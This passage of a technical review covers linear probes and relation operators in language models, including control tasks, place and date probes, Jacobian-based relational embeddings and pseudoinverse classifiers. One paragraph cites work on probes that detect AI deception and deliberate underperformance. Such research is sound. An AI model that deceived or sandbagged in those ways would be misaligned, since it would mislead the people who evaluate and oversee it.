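The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the vectors come from an untrained model, so selectivity depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the vectors as well as on the probe itself.

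Control tasks need adapting to be useful for entities. In Hewitt and Liang's data, most test words also occur in training, and no probe can beat chance on random tags for the words that don't. If every entity occurs only once, all the test entities are new, so a control score at chance is no evidence about the probe. The control becomes informative again if the same entity appears in both the training and test sets in different sentences, or if the random labels depend on a name's last token, so that every name ending in "County" gets the same label.

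Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the reasoning behind selectivity. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information a vector carries about a property, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They also show that, under a mild assumption, a model's context-dependent vectors carry exactly as much information about a property as the sentence itself. For entities, this makes the amount of information uninteresting, because a sufficiently complex probe can get the country from any vector that identifies the word "Paris", just as a person can look it up in an atlas. A linear probe measures how easy the country is to extract, and the restriction to a weighted sum defines what counts as easy.

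Pimentel and colleagues also propose comparing context-dependent vectors with vectors that depend only on the word, which is useful on either view. For parts of speech, the context-dependent vectors from the language model BERT did better in only five of eleven languages.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, extended this concern from the probe to the network. In a simulation with two hidden variables, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a randomly initialised network once it had about 100 units. They suggest also predicting the network's vectors from the variables. At 1,024 units, the variables explained about 20% of the variance in the random network's vectors, compared with 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. Their paper is about vision, and the problem is smaller for facts about entities,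 because a random network receives only the spelling of a name, which reveals little about location apart from cues such as "-ville". Probing an untrained copy of the language model shows how well those cues alone predict location.

### Correlated attributes

Testing a country probe on held-out cities may not reveal that it relies on language, just as testing on held-out countries did not reveal that the calling-code probe relied on region. Suppose that 1,000 test cities include 100 in France and 20 French-speaking ones elsewhere, such as Geneva and Quebec City. A probe that detects only the French language would classify all 120 as being in France, so it would be right on 98% of the test cities but wrong on all 20 French-speaking cities outside France. Reporting accuracy on those 20 separately would reveal the problem, as would a test set in which language and country vary independently.

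Researchers can also fit a classifier to the suspected cue alone and use its score as the baseline. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank instructions, does this with surface features of the prompts. Its best probe scored 0.97 and the baseline came within 17 points of that, a much smaller gap than the one between the probe and chance.

A new dataset is a harder test because its correlations are likely to differ. Recent studies of transfer between datasets mostly concern properties of texts rather than of entities. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, trained probes to detect which social groups a text is about. Linear probes scored 1.00, where 1 is perfect, on almost every model for gender in a set of biographies, but at most 0.31 for the groups targeted in one hate-speech dataset. The gender labels came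 from pronouns, so the probes may have detected little more than the word "she". Some groups were easy to detect in one dataset and hard in another. Probes with a hidden layer were no better overall than linear probes. They transferred better when trained on the largest dataset, and worse when trained on a small one whose labels may have been inconsistent.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) addresses the same problem by restricting which directions a probe can use. Its probes are trained to detect deception in role-playing scenarios, then tested on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Before fitting, the method discards principal components that seem specific to the role-playing data. The equivalent for a country probe would be to discard directions that correlate with language.

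### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 results show how hard it is to exclude a correlated attribute, even with good data. They used ridge regression to predict the locations of nearly 40,000 places, and the dates of people, artistic works and news headlines, from Llama 2's hidden states. In the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, $R^2$ (the share of variance in the true values that the predictions explain) was 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, and only 0.36 for locations in New York City. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly better, so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly.

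They raised the main objection themselves, which is that a model might have a separate direction for "is in France", "is in Japan" and so on, without any map of where the countries are. A latitude probe could then add up these directions, weighting each by its country's latitude, and place every city at the latitude of its country's centre. The map would be in the probe's weights, learned from the labels.

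To test whether the models had learned a map, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data. For each city, they measured the share of places whose predicted location was closer to the city's true location than the city's own prediction was. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the city's country was removed. The probe usually put places in the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence for a learned map, and noted that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

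Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the experiment with fixed word vectors as the missing baseline. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates. Vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, which cannot confuse two places of the same name, reached 0.79. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters reached about 0.89 on the same places, and its median error was 758 km against 2,448 km. Llama therefore improves on the fixed vectors, but a predictor that places every city at the average position of its true country scores 0.96 or more. Within countries, the correlation between Llama's predicted and true latitudes was 0.35. When the training data left out a whole continent, the probes did worse than a constant guess.

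One of Barenholtz's analyses gives more support to the idea of a map. He removed from the hidden states everything that country membership could linearly predict. A new probe trained on what remained had an overall $R^2$ of about 0.01, but within countries its predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at 0.55, up from 0.35 for the original probe. The original probe presumably made little use of this information because differences between countries dominate the squared error. After he also removed what the fixed word vectors could predict, the correlation was still 0.46. Llama 2 therefore encodes more about a place's location than which country it is in, though provinces or regions could explain the rest as well as coordinates could.

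The probes did worse on dates. Nearly all the variance in year of death lies between centuries, and within a century no probe ordered people meaningfully (the correlation for Llama 2 was 0.12). A probe can therefore reach an $R^2$ of 0.8 over almost 3,000 years while recovering little more than the era. The linear form is also open to question. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama 2 with a curve through the hidden states instead of a straight line.

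### Classifying relations from attention heads

Popovič and Färber's probes predict which relation a sentence expresses, so they need more input than the subject vector. The researchers gave four models a sentence with both names blanked out and asked for the completed text. They read each model's state just before it produced the second name, when it had already processed the whole sentence, including any clues after the blank.

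The input to the probe consists of what each attention head adds at that position. For head $h$ and position $t$ this is

$$\Delta_h(t) = W_h \sum_j \alpha_h(t, j)\, v_h(j)$$

where $v_h(j)$ is the vector that the head takes from position $j$, $\alpha_h(t,j)$ is the attention it pays to that position, and $W_h$ maps the sum back into the hidden state. Treating every head separately produces far too many coordinates for a handful of examples. For each relation, Popovič and Färber therefore kept the 3,000 coordinates that best ranked its training examples above the others.

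In the test with five relations and five examples of each, these per-head probes reached 90–91% accuracy, while probes on the combined attention output, which does not keep the heads apart, reached 75–87%. Specialised relation classifiers exceed 97% on a harder version of the task. With a single example per relation, the accuracy of the per-head probes fell to about 40%, below the 59–66% reached by probes on the combined output. The selection step is a likely cause. With one example for each of five relations, a coordinate looks perfect for a relation whenever that relation's example has the highest of the five values, which is true of one coordinate in five by chance.

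With all 16 relations as candidates, average F1 was between 67% and 72%, depending on the model. The average conceals enormous differences, as a selection of results for Llama 3.1 8B shows:

| Relation | F1 | Distinct objects in Wikidata | Links per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| constellation | 99.2% | 88 | 1.00 |
| voice type | 90.7% | 96 | 1.01 |
| crosses (a bridge and a river) | 89.6% | 15,572 | 1.09 |
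| sport | 76.1% | 2,170 | 1.00 |
| follows | 69.8% | 1,706,612 | 1.94 |
| child | 47.6% | 1,216,423 | 2.00 |
| mother | 46.5% | 371,609 | 2.00 |
| spouse | 40.7% | 826,642 | 2.03 |
| part of | 39.8% | 576,931 | 1.66 |

Popovič and Färber found that precision was lower for relations with many possible objects and for those whose pairs have more links between them in Wikidata. They suggest that a model may encode several relations between the same two entities in overlapping directions, which a linear probe cannot separate. The link counts do not support this very well, because Wikidata normally lists a mother on her child's page and the child on hers, and lists a marriage on both partners' pages. These reverse entries alone would produce a count of about two. A simpler possible explanation for the low scores on family relations is that the probe recognised a family relation but guessed which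 of the three it was, which would make it right a third of the time. The correlations cannot settle the matter because there are only 16 relations and the various measures rise and fall together.

Precision was also higher for relations whose example sentences are worded similarly, so the probes may be reacting to words typical of a relation. A probe could, for example, predict "crosses" from the word "bridge" even if the sentence does not say that the bridge crosses anything. Because the probe is linear and each head's output is a sum over earlier tokens, Popovič and Färber could divide every decision exactly among those tokens. They compared each token's contribution with how typical the token was of the predicted relation in the training examples. The average rank correlation was only about 0.1, and 5–8% of the errors closely followed the typical words. They conclude that the probes do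 not rely mainly on such words.

This is convincing for errors, but the count leaves out correct answers, where reliance on a shortcut would go unnoticed. Across all predictions, nearly half of the evidence for the chosen relation came from words typical of that relation. Rewriting the sentences without those words would be a stronger test.

Popovič and Färber also found that probes were more precise for relations whose evidence came from fewer heads. Researchers can measure how concentrated the evidence is without a labelled test set, so they could use it as a warning sign of low precision when labels are scarce.

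### Interpreting high and low accuracy

If a probe scores well above the majority-answer and fixed-vector baselines on new entities, the attribute or a close correlate of it can be read linearly at that layer for entities of that kind. A test set that separates the attribute from its correlates can show whether the probe reads the attribute itself. A high score does not show that only one direction works, or that the model uses any direction the probe found.

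Low scores are harder to interpret. The model may not have learned the facts, in which case it will also fail to complete sentences about them. If it completes the sentences correctly, the information may be in another layer or encoded nonlinearly, or the probe may have had too few training examples. Plotting accuracy against the number of training entities helps check for this last problem. If accuracy is still rising at the largest training set, the low score reflects a shortage of examples rather than a limit of the model.

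Mehri and Schütze provide the best evidence that how well a probe can read a relation from a model's embeddings can differ from how well the model recalls it. They created new relations by replacing each label in an existing relation with a random one, so that every place in Europe, for example, became "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned (further trained) eleven models on some of the places and tested whether the models gave the right animal for the rest. Across 70 relations, success correlated at 0.87–0.92 with the accuracy of a linear probe on the original relation before fine-tuning. Its correlation with how well the model recalled the original facts was only 0.63–0.74, and fell to 0.40–0.58 after they controlled for probe accuracy. When a fine-tuned model got a place wrong, its answer matched one of the probe's top three more often than expected by chance.

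The result shows that probe accuracy predicts what a model can learn from its existing knowledge. It is weaker evidence about how the model recalls that Paris is in Europe. Fine-tuning on "crab" and "zebra", like training a probe, uses a few labelled entities to classify new ones, so whatever makes a relation easy for a probe should also make it easy for fine-tuning. But a model can complete "Paris is located in" through a mechanism that neither of them uses.

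## Relation operators estimated from a model's derivatives

A supervised probe learns its weights from labels, so it can pick up patterns that the model does not use. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this by deriving a matrix for each relation from the model's own computation. A model that completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" must compute the instrument from the name, and the derivatives of any smooth computation give a linear approximation of it. The team called the result a linear relational embedding (LRE), after the method of Paccanaro and Hinton.

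### From a computation to a matrix

Let $s$ be the subject vector for Miles Davis at some layer, and $o$ the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Between the two lie the remaining layers, which also use the rest of the prompt, $c$. Together they define a function

$$o = F(s, c)$$

To evaluate $F$ for some other vector, a researcher keeps the prompt, overwrites the hidden state at "Davis" and lets the remaining layers run.

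$F$ is far from linear, but near a particular subject vector $s_0$ a linear function can approximate it, just as a tangent approximates a curve. The slope of this tangent is a matrix $J$, called the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the output changes with coordinate $j$ of the subject vector. In GPT-J, the main model in the study, $J$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The approximation is

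$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \big(F(s_0, c) - Js_0\big)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every $s$, so the right-hand side is a matrix times the subject vector, plus a constant.

A tangent at Miles Davis need not fit Carol Jantsch, who plays the tuba. Hernandez and colleagues therefore compute the matrix and the constant at eight subjects $s_1, \dots, s_8$ and average them:

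$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \big(F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

These formulas assume that $F(s, c)$ equals $Ws + b$ plus an error that varies by subject. If the error and its derivative both average zero, the formulas give unbiased estimates of $W$ and $b$. Averaging cannot remove an error that has the same direction for every subject.

Each of the eight prompts also contains the other seven examples, written out in full. Hernandez and colleagues give a shortened prompt for sports, which pairs LeBron James with basketball and Roger Federer with tennis, then ends with an unfinished sentence about Lionel Messi. Without the examples, a model might continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "lead" or "first", and the derivative would describe how it arrives at that word instead of at an instrument. The derivative concerns only the last subject in the prompt.

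The examples could also add information about the relation to the subject vector, because that vector depends on all the preceding words. To check, Hernandez and colleagues applied the finished operators to subject vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name. Faithfulness was similar, so the operators do not need subject vectors that contain information from the examples.

The method does not fit weights to labels, and the objects appear only as words in the prompts. Eight examples are enough because each one supplies a complete matrix, whereas in a regression each would supply only one input vector and one output vector. For most relations, performance levelled off after about five examples. The computation is slow because the standard algorithm for derivatives yields one row of $J$ per pass through the network. Valer and colleagues needed about 30 minutes for one relation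 at one layer.

### Why the slope needs scaling

$W$ turned out to underestimate how much the output changes between subjects. Hernandez and colleagues compared the change that $W$ predicts with the true change as one subject vector turns into another. The true change was on average 2.5 times as large for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times as large for countries and their capitals. They therefore multiply the matrix by a number $\beta$ greater than 1:

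$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

They trace the problem to layer normalization, which brings each hidden state to a standard size before a layer uses it, and again before the unembedding. A simplified version, which only divides a vector by its length, shows why the slope comes out too small. Suppose that two subjects have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both already have length 1, so normalization leaves them unchanged, and moving from one subject to the other changes the output by (−1, 1). At (1, 0), however, a small change in the first coordinate only makes the vector longer or shorter, and normalization cancels it. The derivatives at the two points are

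$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $W$ predicts a change of (−½, ½). The direction is right, the size is half what it should be, and $\beta = 2$ corrects it. The error has the same sign at both subjects, which is the kind that averaging cannot remove.

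For two vectors of equal length at an angle $\theta$, the averaged derivative recovers a fraction $\cos^2(\theta/2)$ of the true change. A ratio of 4 would require an angle of 120 degrees, which is implausibly wide for two countries, so a single normalization cannot account for the measurements. A transformer has many normalizations in sequence, along with other nonlinear parts. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reports that a model's Jacobian reproduces its output almost exactly when the normalizations, the attention weights and the nonlinear factor in each MLP are held fixed. However, the resulting linear map is specific to one input, and a relation operator has to work for many.

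The role of $\beta$ is easiest to see in a variant by Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, in which $\beta$ also scales the derivatives inside the constant:

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \big[F(s_i, c_i) + \beta J_i (s - s_i)\big]$$

The first term is the average output for the eight examples, and only the second depends on the subject. If the second term is too small, the operator returns nearly the same object for every subject.

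Hernandez and colleagues chose one $\beta$ per model. With $\beta = 0$, the original formula gives the same answer for every subject and agrees with GPT-J 17% of the time on average. Agreement rises to 43% with the unscaled derivative ($\beta = 1$) and 59% at their chosen value of 2.25, then falls slowly to 52% at 5. The exact value matters little within a broad range, but the unscaled derivative would have made many relations look much less linear than they are.

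### Faithfulness across 47 relations

An operator is faithful for a subject if it leads to the same next token as the full model. In symbols, with $D$ for the final step that turns a hidden state into a score for every token,

$$\arg\max_t D(\text{LRE}(s))_t = \arg\max_t D(F(s, c))_t$$

and faithfulness is the share of test subjects for which this holds. The operator has to pick the right token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which is much harder than choosing from a short list of countries. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same word for accuracy against the true object. The two definitions differ only where the model itself is wrong.

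Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations with about 11,000 subject–object pairs. Of these relations, 26 are factual, 8 concern common sense (the colour of a fruit), 6 are linguistic (the past tense of a verb) and 7 concern stereotypes (the gender associated with an occupation). They tested only pairs that the model completes correctly, which in GPT-J was about half. For each relation they repeated the procedure 24 times with different sets of eight examples. A selection of the results for GPT-J:

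| Relation | Distinct objects | Test pairs GPT-J gets right | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjective, comparative | 57 | 60 | 98% |
| country, largest city | 24 | 16 | 92% |
| country, capital | 24 | 16 | 88% |
| athlete, sport | 5 | 244 | 76% |
| landmark, continent | 5 | 798 | 56% |
| person, occupation | 31 | 132 | 49% |
| landmark, country | 91 | 565 | 36% |
| company, headquarters | 163 | 316 | 21% |
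| person, mother | 962 | 183 | 14% |
| person, father | 968 | 206 | 7% |
| company, CEO | 287 | 90 | 6% |

Faithfulness was at least 60% for 22 of the 46 relations with a reported score, or 48%. This share overstates the results for factual knowledge, because only 7 of the 26 factual relations reached 60%. All six of the scored stereotype relations did, but several of them have only two possible answers. The 68% faithfulness for "occupation, typical age" is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the best factual results are based on very few cases, such as the 16 countries left for testing capitals.

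The ranking of relations is more consistent across models than any single score. GPT-J's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of GPT-2 XL and 0.71 with those of LLaMA-13B. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B, a model from 2025, and obtained 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers, almost the same as in GPT-J. Wording also made little difference, as four ways of asking for a capital, including a full question, gave scores between 84% and 87%.

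Faithfulness depends strongly on the layer that supplies the subject vector. For athletes and their sports, it was high from layer 7 to 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers and then collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the late layers replace information about the athlete with information about the next word, which in their prompts is "plays". They tested this by deleting "plays the sport of", so that "basketball" came directly after "LeBron James". Faithfulness then kept improving in the late layers, as expected if their explanation is right.

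### Comparison with other linear maps

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four simpler methods. The first applies the unembedding directly to the subject vector, with no matrix or constant for the relation. The second adds the average difference between object and subject vectors to the subject vector, like the offset method for word vectors. The third is a linear regression fitted to predict the object vector from the subject vector, using the same number of examples as the LRE. The fourth applies the LRE to the subject's input embedding, before any layer has processed it.

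The LRE was the most faithful in every category. The poor result on input embeddings shows that the operator usually depends on what the early layers add, not just on the name. The offset failed because a constant alone is not enough for many relations.

The regression was at a severe disadvantage because eight pairs of vectors can show it how the output varies along at most eight of 4,096 directions. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted ridge regressions to more data, using three quarters of the pairs in each of 28 relations from the same dataset, again only pairs that the model completes correctly. Average faithfulness on held-out pairs was 53–56% in four newer models, against about 20% for always giving the relation's most common answer. The paper included only relations with at least 41 pairs, and on the 28 relations of that size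 the LRE averages 52% in GPT-J. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the LRE's advantage over regression is that it needs few examples.

Other methods have outperformed the LRE. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole transformer as a linear operator by fixing the attention weights, normalizations and nonlinear factors at their values for a given input. It then averages this operator over three examples of a relation. In Pythia-1B, a small model, the averaged operator matched the model's answers more often than an LRE did on most of the relations tested.

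Valer and colleagues trained linear probes to reproduce a model's answers to questions about whole sentences, such as their tense or language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes matched the model's answers with an F1 of 0.95 for tense and 0.98 for language. The LRE came close only on whether a sentence is true. The LRE was estimated from five examples, while the probes were trained on thousands, and the two methods used different prompts. Even so, the embeddings contained linearly readable information about tense and language that the LRE did not capture.

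### The attribute lens

An operator accepts any vector of the right size, so one can apply it to hidden states other than the subject vector it was made for. Hernandez and colleagues call this an attribute lens. For a hidden state $h$ at any token and layer, it shows the highest-scoring tokens of $D(\text{LRE}(h))$. On the text "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports shows basketball and the lens for universities shows Princeton. Bradley, a former US senator, played basketball and studied at Princeton.

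They tested the lens on prompts that lead the model to a wrong answer. One kind of prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then begins the sentence a third time. Another states the falsehood once and adds an instruction to repeat it exactly. GPT-J would have completed all of these facts correctly without the distraction. Across 11,891 prompts of each kind, the results were:

| Prompt | Model's top answer correct | Lens's top answer correct | Correct answer in lens's top three |
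|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | 2% | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | 3% | 63% | 78% |

The lens decodes the vector at the last mention of the subject, so it often still yields "London" from the vector at "England" when the model goes on to write "Oslo". The operator therefore does more than predict the model's answer to the prompt, since that prediction would also have been "Oslo".

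The Jacobian lens, a related tool from 2026, is not built for a specific relation. Rohweder and colleagues describe it as averaging the Jacobian over many varied prompts and output positions and leaving out the constant. It therefore shows which words a vector makes more likely in general, whereas the attribute lens reads out a particular attribute of the subject.

### Morphology without a constant

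Paccanaro and Hinton's original operators had no constant. To find out how much of the LRE's success comes from $W$ and how much from the constant $b$, Xia and Kalita compared the full LRE with $Ws$ alone. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, the word pairs that Drozd and colleagues had used for word vectors. They turned the pairs into prompts and built operators for 38 of the 40 relations, using eight examples as before. They set the full LRE's scaling factor $\beta$ to 7, which worked best on these data. Scaling makes no difference to $Ws$, because multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change which token scores highest.

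In GPT-J, the results were:

| Relations | $Ws$ alone | $\beta Ws + b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology (14 relations) | 90% | 95% |
| All others | 40% | 61% |

Morphology here means changes in the form of a word, such as "child" to "children" or "teach" to "teacher". The operator handled irregular plurals as well as regular ones, so it does more than append an "s". Results for Llama-7B were similar.

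Adding only a constant to the subject vector worked fairly well for facts and word meanings, but not for inflection. In Llama-7B, on prompts in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, $Ws$ scored 56% on plurals and the full LRE 68%. On the colours of things, they scored 19% and 70%, and adding the constant alone scored 45%. The constant plausibly helps because the vector for a banana already favours "yellow" among colours, so a constant that favours colours in general is often enough. A relation that needs a constant is no less readable by a linear probe, since most probes include one.

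The morphology scores are less impressive than they look because, like the LRE scores, they count only the first token of the answer. The 50 words beginning with "over" in the test set have only four different first tokens, and those beginning with "un" have seven, so an operator that always returns the prefix would do well on both. Similarly, if the tokenizer splits "righteousness" after "righteous", an operator can succeed by copying the adjective. Xia and Kalita counted how often the top token of $Ws$, at a fixed layer, was the complete word. This was true for all 42 plurals they counted but only 7 of 48 nouns in "-ness". For 35 of the other 41 nouns, the top token was the bare stem. Plurals are therefore better evidence for a linear map than the average over all 14 relations.

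### First tokens, filtered facts and tuning

Shared first tokens are a problem for some factual relations too. The dataset's 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J, because so many names begin with "University". When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo-3-7B where people had studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. An operator that always produced this token would be faithful in most of these cases without distinguishing one university from another, so GPT-J's score of 64% on this relation is weak evidence that its operator distinguishes universities. For most relations the problem is minor, since on average 93% of objects have a first token of their own. Shared first tokens also make agreement easier, so they cannot explain the low scores for parents and CEOs.

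An operator that describes how a model finds capitals should also reproduce the model's mistakes, but restricting the test to facts the model gets right removes every case that could show this. The restriction also favours well-known subjects, whose vectors may be unusually rich. Rohweder and colleagues kept the model's wrong answers in the test and still found the gap between capitals and fathers, so the restriction did not create it. However, their scores include the eight subjects from which they estimated each operator.

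Tuning can also raise the scores. Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers and six values of $\beta$ per relation and reported the best of the 36 combinations on the subjects they scored. Xia and Kalita reported the best of seven layers. In relations with few subjects, one subject can change the score by several percentage points, so which combination comes out best will depend partly on luck. Hernandez and colleagues instead selected $\beta$ for the agreement between faithfulness and the success of edits, and the layer for the success of edits alone, so they did not choose either to maximise faithfulness.

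### What an operator reveals about the model

If an operator is faithful, one matrix and one constant can replace the remaining layers without changing the top answer, at least for subjects like those in the test. For capitals in GPT-J, where the operator starts from layer 3, that is 25 of the 28 layers. This result relates the input of $F$ to its output but leaves open how the model computes one from the other. The layers move information between tokens and pass it through many nonlinear steps rather than multiplying by $W$, and quite different sequences of steps can have the same average slope.

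Unlike a supervised probe, the operator gives some evidence of which directions in the subject vector the model uses. Each entry of the Jacobian measures how a small change in the subject vector affects the model's output, so directions that the model ignores contribute nothing to $W$. But replacing one country with another is a large change, and the need for $\beta$ shows that the effects of small changes do not predict the size of the effects of large ones. Editing the subject vector can directly test whether the model uses these directions. Hernandez and colleagues made such edits by inverting the operator, and the edits succeeded more often than the operator predicted the right answer.

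Low faithfulness, like a low probe score, can result from a nonlinear computation or the wrong choice of layer. It can also occur when a good linear map exists but the averaged derivative does not recover it, as happened with tense and language in Llama.

Hernandez and colleagues favour the explanation that GPT-J computes company CEOs nonlinearly, since no linear method they tried exceeded 6% although the model names dozens of CEOs correctly. They suggest that there are too many possible names for a single layer to encode linearly. They may be right, but apart from the LRE, the only method that learned a matrix was the regression on eight examples. A regression on all the companies that GPT-J gets right would be a fairer test. It would still be hard, because nearly every company has a different CEO, so the regression would have to produce names that were not in its training data.

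## From a relation operator to attribute classifiers by pseudoinverse

An LRE takes the vector for Paris and returns something close to the vector for France. A probe for "located in country: France" needs the reverse, a direction along which the vectors of French cities lie. To find one, Chanin and colleagues estimate an LRE for "located in country", invert its matrix and apply the inverse to the object vector for France. The result is a linear relational concept (LRC), a list of weights whose dot product with a subject vector gives that subject's score. A single operator gives one LRC for every country in the data.

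The exact inverse of an estimated matrix would make a poor probe because it amplifies the many directions that the matrix shrinks almost to zero. Splitting the matrix into separate directions and inverting only the strongest avoids this problem.

### Singular values and the truncated pseudoinverse

If one feeds every vector of length 1 into a matrix, the inputs form a sphere and the outputs form an ellipsoid, because the matrix stretches some directions more than others. Singular value decomposition finds the axes of this ellipsoid and the inputs that land on them. It writes any matrix as a sum:

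$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes, sorted from largest to smallest. To compute $Ws$, one takes the component of $s$ along each $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i u_i$, and adds the results.

A small example is

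$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix maps $(x, y)$ to $(2y, x)$, so (3, 4) becomes (8, 3). Its singular values are 2 and 1. The stronger input direction is $v_1 = (0, 1)$, and its output direction is $u_1 = (1, 0)$. The inverse halves the first coordinate and then swaps the two, which turns (8, 3) back into (3, 4).

The same recipe inverts any square matrix that has no singular value of zero:

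$$W^{-1} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, v_i u_i^\top$$

Where a singular value is zero, the matrix erases the input direction, and no inverse can recover it. The pseudoinverse simply leaves those terms out. The truncated pseudoinverse also leaves out the terms with small singular values and keeps the $k$ largest:

$$W_k^\dagger = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, v_i u_i^\top$$

The number $k$ is the rank of the inverse. Small singular values are left out because dividing by them magnifies errors. If an object vector is off by 0.01 along an output direction whose singular value is 0.001, the recovered subject vector is off by 10. An LRE has many such small errors, since the model is not really linear and the matrix is an average over a few examples.

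Hernandez and colleagues had already used a truncated pseudoinverse to edit subject vectors. In GPT-J, the edits worked better as the rank rose to about 256 and worse after that, while the faithfulness of the operator remained stable. This is because a direction with a tiny singular value adds almost nothing to $Ws$, so keeping it does the operator no harm, but it can outweigh all the other directions in the inverse.

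### The LRC algorithm

For a relation such as "located in country", Chanin and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect prompts such as "Paris is located in the country of", put four completed examples of the relation in front of each, and drop any prompt that the model completes wrongly.
2. Choose up to 20 of these prompts, spread as evenly as possible over the countries, and average their derivatives to get $W$ and $b$.
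3. Compute the truncated pseudoinverse $W^\dagger$, with rank 192.
4. For every training prompt about a French city, take the object vector $o$ and compute $W^\dagger(o - b)$.
5. Average the results and scale the average to length 1. This is $v_{\text{France}}$.
6. Repeat the last two steps for each of the other countries.

A new city with subject vector $s$ then goes to the country with the largest dot product:

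$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{o}\; v_o \cdot s$$

Only estimating $W$ and $b$ requires derivatives, and the same estimate is used for all the countries. Adding a country requires at least one prompt about a city there, to supply an object vector, but no new operator.

Chanin and colleagues tested the method on the relations collected by Hernandez and colleagues, excluding those in which each subject has a different object. They also dropped any of the remaining 39 relations with fewer than five test examples. Where possible, they held out half of each object's subjects for testing. The test prompts had no worked examples, so the test vectors came from a different context than the fitting vectors. Averaged over relations, the LRCs chose the right object 81% of the time in both Llama 2 7B and GPT-J. This figure is not comparable with the faithfulness of an LRE, because an LRE has to find the right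 token in the entire vocabulary.

### How the operator differs from an LRE

An LRE must output a final hidden state that the unembedding can turn into a word. An LRC never turns an object vector into a word, so Chanin and colleagues could average over all the object's tokens and use an earlier layer.

In Llama 2 7B, the subject vector comes from layer 17 and the object vector from layer 21, so the operator has to approximate four layers of computation instead of the 14 that lead to the end of the model.

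The scaling factor $\beta$ doesn't affect the resulting classifier. Multiplying $W$ by $\beta$ divides its pseudoinverse by $\beta$, which changes the length of $W^\dagger(o - b)$ but not its direction, and the last step of the algorithm sets the length to 1. This holds because $b$ doesn't depend on $\beta$ in the original LRE. In the variant by Rohweder and colleagues, $\beta$ also scales the derivatives inside the constant $b$, so different values of $\beta$ would give different directions.

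### A worked example

Suppose that vectors have three coordinates, and that an estimated operator has $b = 0$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 2, 1 and 0.01, and the singular directions are the coordinate axes. The object vector is (2, 0, 0.03) for France and (0, 1, −0.02) for China. A new city has the subject vector (0.9, 0.2, −0.3).

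The forward operator maps the city to (1.8, 0.2, −0.003), which is far closer to France than to China. The full inverse should give the same result but does not, because it multiplies the three coordinates of an object vector by 0.5, 1 and 100, and so increases France's negligible third coordinate from 0.03 to 3. The rank-2 inverse sets that coordinate to zero.

| | France, before scaling | China, before scaling | City's score for France | City's score for China |
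|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse | (1, 0, 3) | (0, 1, −2) | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Rank-2 inverse | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Each score is a dot product with a direction scaled to length 1. China scores higher with the full inverse because the third coordinate dominates both directions, even though it has almost no influence on the operator's output. France scores higher with the rank-2 inverse.

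### What the construction computes

The rest of this derivation follows from the formulas and is not a result that Chanin and colleagues report. Suppose first that the operator is exact for French cities, so that $o = Ws + b$. Then

$$W_k^\dagger(o - b) = W_k^\dagger W s = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v_i \cdot s)\, v_i$$

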